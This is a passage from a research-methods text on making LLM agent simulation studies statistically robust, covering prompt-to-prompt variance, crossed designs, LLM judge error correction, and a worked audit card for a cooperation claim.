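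2. List the choices that could change the result, such as the persona, the wording of the rules, the format of the history, and the scaffold's treatment of unreadable replies.
3. Fix the model version. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends recording the version and the dates of use, keeping every raw reply, and using models with downloadable weights where possible.
4. Vary the listed choices in a crossed design, in which every persona layout appears both with and without messages.
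5. Use the same random seeds in the conditions being compared.
6. Treat the run as the unit of analysis, however many moves it contains.
7. Report how much the results vary as well as their average.

A study of rare actions also needs the special estimators described earlier, and a study that may look staged to the model needs checks for evaluation awareness.

### Why more runs of one prompt barely help

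Let the outcome be the share of cooperative moves, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the averages for different, equally acceptable prompts have a standard deviation of σ_p = 0.20, and that runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ_r = 0.40. If the team tests P prompts with R runs each, the variance formula from the dictator-game experiment leads to this standard error for the overall average:

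SE = √(σ_p²/P + σ_r²/(P × R))

The table shows three ways to spend 300 runs:

| Prompts | Runs of each | σ_p²/P | σ_r²/(P × R) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.0400 | 0.0005 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.043 |

Every row has the same total number of runs, so the contribution from chance stays the same and only the contribution from the prompts changes. With a single prompt, all 300 runs share that prompt's effect on cooperation, so averaging them can't remove it. Even 30,000 runs would lower the standard error only from 0.201 to 0.200.

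A team that overlooked the variation between prompts would calculate 0.40/√300 = 0.023 and report a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, when the correct margin is 39 points. Its 95% interval would contain the average over all acceptable prompts only about 18% of the time. With 30,000 runs, the interval would be narrower and would contain that average less than 2% of the time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in real data in which language models judged matches between chatbots. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

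By the formula, 300 prompts with one run each would do even better, with a standard error of 0.026. But the team would then be unable to tell a prompt's effect from luck, a confusion that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes as common in studies of prompting. Someone also has to write and check each prompt. If a new prompt costs k times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is

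R = (σ_r/σ_p) × √k

With the standard deviations above and k = 25, this gives 2 × 5 = 10 runs per prompt.

All of this assumes that the claim covers a whole family of prompts. A company that only wants to know how an agent behaves under the one prompt it will use can ignore σ_p, and 300 runs of that prompt are a good test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

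### Crossed designs

When studies differ in several ways at once, their results can conflict without anyone knowing why. Wu and colleagues describe three studies of cooperation. In the first, the models forgave opponents who defected up to 30% of the time. In the second, they defected permanently after a single betrayal. In the third, most of them greedily used up a shared resource. The studies used different games, prompts and models, any of which could explain the disagreement.

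Varying one choice at a time is better than testing a single set-up, but it can miss effects that appear only when choices are combined, which is why the wargame experiment proposed earlier has four versions. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 20 included at least a partial sensitivity analysis, but nine varied only one dimension.

In a crossed design, researchers can divide the total variance into components: one for prompts, one for models, one for prompts that affect some models more than others, and one for chance. Kishore explains how to do this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. The worked example has four versions of a prompt, three models and five runs of each combination, all used to rate 120 short texts. The outcome is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in average ratings that reflects real differences between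 the texts:

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In Kishore's artificially generated data, four ratings spread over two prompts and two models are more reliable than five from one prompt and one model. These numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

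In real data, the main source of variance differs from task to task. When Messing analysed a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. On multiple-choice questions with an answer key, about 80% of the variance came from differences between the questions. A team should therefore run a small pilot with its own simulation before deciding what to vary most.

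A crossed design also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the effect of exchanging a message varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the team uses the same ten prompts with and without messages, and runs each 30 times per condition, the standard error of the effect is 0.036. With a separate set of ten prompts for each condition, it would be 0.095, because a prompt that encourages cooperation would raise the average in only one condition.

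Pairing seeds can remove some of the chance variation in the same way. The seed might determine who knows whom in a simulated town or the order of the options in a menu, so two runs with the same seed start from the same situation. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of a difference based on n pairs is

σ_r × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With 30 pairs and σ_r = 0.40, the standard error of the difference is 0.103 when ρ = 0 and 0.073 when ρ = 0.5, a reduction equal to that from doubling the number of runs. The scaffold's seed doesn't control how a company's servers sample from the model, so pairing helps little when most of the random variation comes from that sampling.

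### Counting runs and reporting their spread

Thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 moves, but the moves in a game depend on one another. If a game has m moves and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the moves provide as much information as

total moves/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 600 moves are worth about 57. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and treating the 2,400 answers as independent would have overstated the precision more than fivefold.

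The simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics. If the team wants to keep the individual moves, it can fit a mixed model, a regression that allows for shared variation within each run and each prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this approach, with each independently started session as the experimental unit. It also warns that large samples of dependent data make statistical significance easy to reach.

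A study should report the average for every prompt and the standard deviations between prompts and between runs, because an average alone can hide important differences. In NIST's analysis, a group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. On the set about simple tables, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from question to question.

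A plot of the individual runs is also useful, because a cooperation rate of 50% could mean that every game was mixed or that half the games had full cooperation and half had none.

Researchers should also report the number of unreadable replies in each condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, the scaffold responds to an unreadable reply by asking once more, and it records a defection if the second reply is also unreadable. A layout that produced more unreadable replies would therefore make the model look less cooperative.

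The report should include every configuration the team tried. Suppose the team tries ten prompts, whose cooperation rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and publishes only the one with the highest rate. On average, that rate will be about 31 percentage points above the mean for all acceptable prompts.

### Control conditions and multiple tests

If cooperation rises after agents exchange a message, the cause may be the extra text in the prompt rather than the message's content. Evaluators can test this by having some agents exchange a message of similar length about an unrelated topic, such as the weather.

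The team should also run the unchanged game twice, as two separate conditions, to see how large a difference chance produces. In the earlier study of personal assistants, nearly half of one model's failures disappeared when the researchers reran the same cases. Finally, the team could use the earlier check for recitation and change the payoffs so that cooperating is best. If the agents don't respond to that change, a finding that messages have no effect would mean little.

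Each additional comparison increases the chance of a false positive. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if nothing has any effect. Ye and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first result is significant, because the procedure stops when the second p-value exceeds its limit, even though the third is below 0.05.

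The correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests are grouped together. Ye and colleagues made 96 comparisons between pairs of conditions in games between two agents, and corrected them in 24 separate groups of three or six. Even if none of the changes had mattered, we would expect about one group to contain a false positive. Their 75-point effect of persona layout would remain significant under any correction, but a 1.3-point effect in DeepSeek might not. A team can avoid much of the problem by naming one main comparison in advance and calling the rest exploratory.

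### Checking a model that acts as judge

When agents write free text or use tools, researchers often use another language model to judge whether the behavior counts as cooperation, deception or harm. Running the judge twice is a poor test of its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), model judges matched their own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2%. Built-in scoring can also be wrong, so people need to label a representative sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

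An evaluation should compare automated labels with human labels separately for each category. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared automated labels with one person's. The two agreed in 35 of the 38 cases that the person had labelled as compliance, but in only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". The overall agreement of 69% would have hidden this difference. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell which labels were wrong.

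A model judge may be least reliable at the task a safety study needs it for, which is identifying specific kinds of bad behaviour. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a model's overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, but their agreement on which kinds of bad behaviour had occurred was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sometimes the category a judge has to apply is unclear. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people labelled the same 30 answers according to whether a model had given in to pressure. Their agreement was 0.395, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. A clearer definition of giving in to pressure might solve this problem, which a better judge wouldn't.

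If the human labels are trustworthy, researchers can correct for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other runs it correctly leaves unflagged. The standard correction is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

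Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of runs as deceptive. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1.3%, so most of the flags were false alarms. If the specificity were 0.93, false alarms would account for all the flags. A specificity estimated from 100 honest runs could easily be off by 2 points, so the margin of error on the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

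A judge can also favour one condition over another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists biases towards a model's own writing and towards answers in certain positions. The judge should therefore come from a different model family than the agents and should not be told which condition it is rating. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the artificial data, and the ratings still passed every standard check of agreement with people. Only a direct comparison of text length with the gap between model and human ratings revealed this preference. If agents in one condition write longer messages, such a bias could produce the whole effect.

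Averaging over several judges reduced error more than any other single change in Messing's data, but it can't remove a bias that the judges share.

### TRAILS and the audit card

To help researchers decide what to vary, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It uses the distinction from the first section between changes of substance and changes of presentation, which it calls design and representation. The design choices fall into three levels:

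| Level | Design choices |
|---|---|
| Agent (micro) | Model and sampling settings, persona and goals, beliefs and reasoning, memory |
| Interaction (meso) | Who can act, when and how; interventions such as moderation |
| System (macro) | Networks, feeds and institutions; number and mix of agents |

The representation choices are the format, the wording, the order and placement of instructions, the presentation of the history, and the order of otherwise identical interactions.

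Researchers then fill in a Social Simulation Audit Card for each claim. They state the claim, classify each planned change, and decide before seeing any results what would count as preserving the claim. They also record whether each change is relevant to the claim, meaning that it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or social theory. After the runs, they report the effects and choose one of four verdicts:

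- Robust: the claim held under every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
- Scope-limited: it held only under some of the relevant conditions.
- Implementation-sensitive: an irrelevant choice substantially changed the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the tests were too narrow or too imprecise.

In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues varied how strongly a simulated social network connected agents who already agreed. In the least clustered network, 46.2% of interactions stayed within an opinion group, compared with about 54% in the other two. If an echo chamber means that most interactions stay within the group, the claim that one forms is scope-limited, because it holds only in the two more clustered networks. Their later paper instead calls the claim "inconclusive" because it sets no criterion for what counts as an echo chamber.

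The same two papers show that audits need repeating. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten recent posts instead of five significantly strengthened the grouping, but changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the second, how often agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of posts did not. Both papers used 30 runs per condition, but their statistical tests differed, and other settings may have too.

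A simulation study needs a more thorough audit when it makes a stronger claim. A study that uses a simulation to suggest ideas should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as that selective exposure causes polarisation, also has to hold under reasonable changes to the agents, memory, interaction rules and environment. Claims about policy need the broadest and most precise audits, because people may take the simulated effects as forecasts. Ye and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for these levels, so researchers still have to judge how much testing is enough.

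### A short audit of a cooperation study

The example card below uses Ye and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2. The criterion is simple, for illustration. A real audit would set its criterion before the first run.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperate in most rounds of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Criterion | Cooperation stays above 50% under every change |
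| Held constant | Payoffs, number of rounds, sampling settings |
| Persona layout (representation, irrelevant) | Paragraph 98.2%, table 97.0%, list 23.0% |
| Wording of the game (representation, relevant) | Differences of up to 19.3 points |
| Format of the history (representation, irrelevant) | Differences of up to 6.2 points |
| Runs | 30 per condition, with paired seeds |
| Not tested | Other payoffs, game lengths and goals; opponents running on a different model |
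| Verdict | Implementation-sensitive |

The list alone is enough to reject the claim, because it lowers cooperation below 50% without changing the game. The claim could be narrowed to agents with paragraph personas, but few readers would find that an interesting fact about cooperation.

The published results also appear sensitive to something that isn't on the card. Moralised wording raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard wording, so the rate with the standard wording can't have been above 80.7%. Yet the same paragraph persona produced 98.2% cooperation in the layout experiment, which described the same game in slightly different words. An unplanned difference between the experiments apparently shifted the result by at least 17 points.

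The verdict applies only to this model. The claim that none of these changes shifts cooperation by more than 10 points would hold for DeepSeek V3.2, whose largest difference is 8.8 points, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Choosing a yardstick

A result can hold in every set-up and still be wrong about people or about real use. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that 7 had no human data for comparison. The right comparison depends on the claim, and each of the usual comparisons has gaps.

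When agents stand in for people, the natural comparison is with human players. Game theory and economics have plenty of human data, while research on social networks and culture often has none. The people in an experiment may not represent the population the claim is about, and they usually play for small stakes or none. Their results also have a margin of error, which is about 14 percentage points for a rate near 50% in a wargame with 48 human teams. People may respond to wording too, so a fair comparison would give them several versions of the instructions.

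Optimal play is a suitable standard for claims about skill, because researchers can calculate it without recruiting anyone. But the calculation requires a complete description of the payoffs and the opponent, which few open-ended simulations have. The standard can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a wargame's score ignores civilian deaths, for example, the optimal player may give advice that no sensible government would want.

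Historical cases have real stakes, but the model may already know how they ended. Wu and colleagues warn that it can recognise a case even after researchers remove the identifying details. Each case also has only one outcome. If an agent attacks in 20% of runs of a crisis that ended peacefully, the agent might be too aggressive, or the real leaders might have been lucky. Even ten peaceful crises, treated as independent, would be compatible with a 26% chance of war in each.

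Records of real deployment are the most direct way to test claims about how an agent will behave at work. But companies rarely share these records, which cover only the models and tasks that people already use. They can also miss harm that nobody noticed. Operators tend to keep agents away from dangerous situations, so a lack of recorded harm may be due more to the operators' caution than to the agent's.

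Comparing a simulation with two references can help when the references fail for different reasons. A negotiating agent that matches both human players in a new game and records of real negotiations is more credible than one that matches only one of them. If the claim is only that one configuration leads to more cooperation than another, the second configuration is the reference, and no outside one is needed.

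### Objections about cost and arbitrary choices

TRAILS has 13 dimensions. With two options for each, a fully crossed design has 8,192 configurations, and running each one 30 times would take about 246,000 runs. No small laboratory could do that many runs of a complicated simulation.

Much of the benefit requires no extra runs, however. In the example with 300 runs, using 30 prompts instead of one reduced the standard error by almost four-fifths. When testing is expanded, the first additions help most. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

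Engineers have long used fractional designs, which test a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. Thirty-two configurations are enough to estimate the average effect of each of the 13 choices without confusing it with interactions between pairs of choices. With 15 runs of each configuration (480 in total) and a standard deviation of 0.40 between runs, each effect would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The team could then test every combination of the few choices that matter most.

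Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, testing a wide range of options for each, and using several model families before making claims about language-model agents in general. But intuition about which choices are closest can be wrong. Ye and colleagues treat the format of the history as a low priority for claims about cooperation, yet changing it shifted Gemini's cooperation rate by up to 13.8 points. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss.

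Some simulations will remain too expensive to audit, but researchers can still list what they left untested.

The other objection is that someone has to choose the variations, and that choice is arbitrary too. Even a reasonable choice can completely change the conclusion. In Messing's multiple-choice test, four prompts together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing reasonably excluded that prompt because it changed the required answer format.

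A biased researcher could hide sensitivity to prompt wording by testing near-identical paraphrases, or exaggerate it by including prompts that change the task. To prevent this, Kishore recommends fixing the content first, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before any data are collected. Kishore also recommends using six to ten versions, because a few prompts give a very uncertain estimate of how much results vary between prompts. If results across four prompts have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.11 to 0.75, even with enough runs of each prompt to make chance variation between runs negligible.

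These rules can't make the choice of variations objective. There is no official list of all reasonable prompts, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. But using a single prompt is also a subjective choice, and it leaves more room for abuse. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label text, in which a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects just by choosing the model and prompt.

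Publishing every prompt with its result makes the choice of prompts easier to challenge. A critic who thinks three of the 30 prompts changed the game being simulated can remove them and recalculate the average, or add ten others and rerun the simulation.
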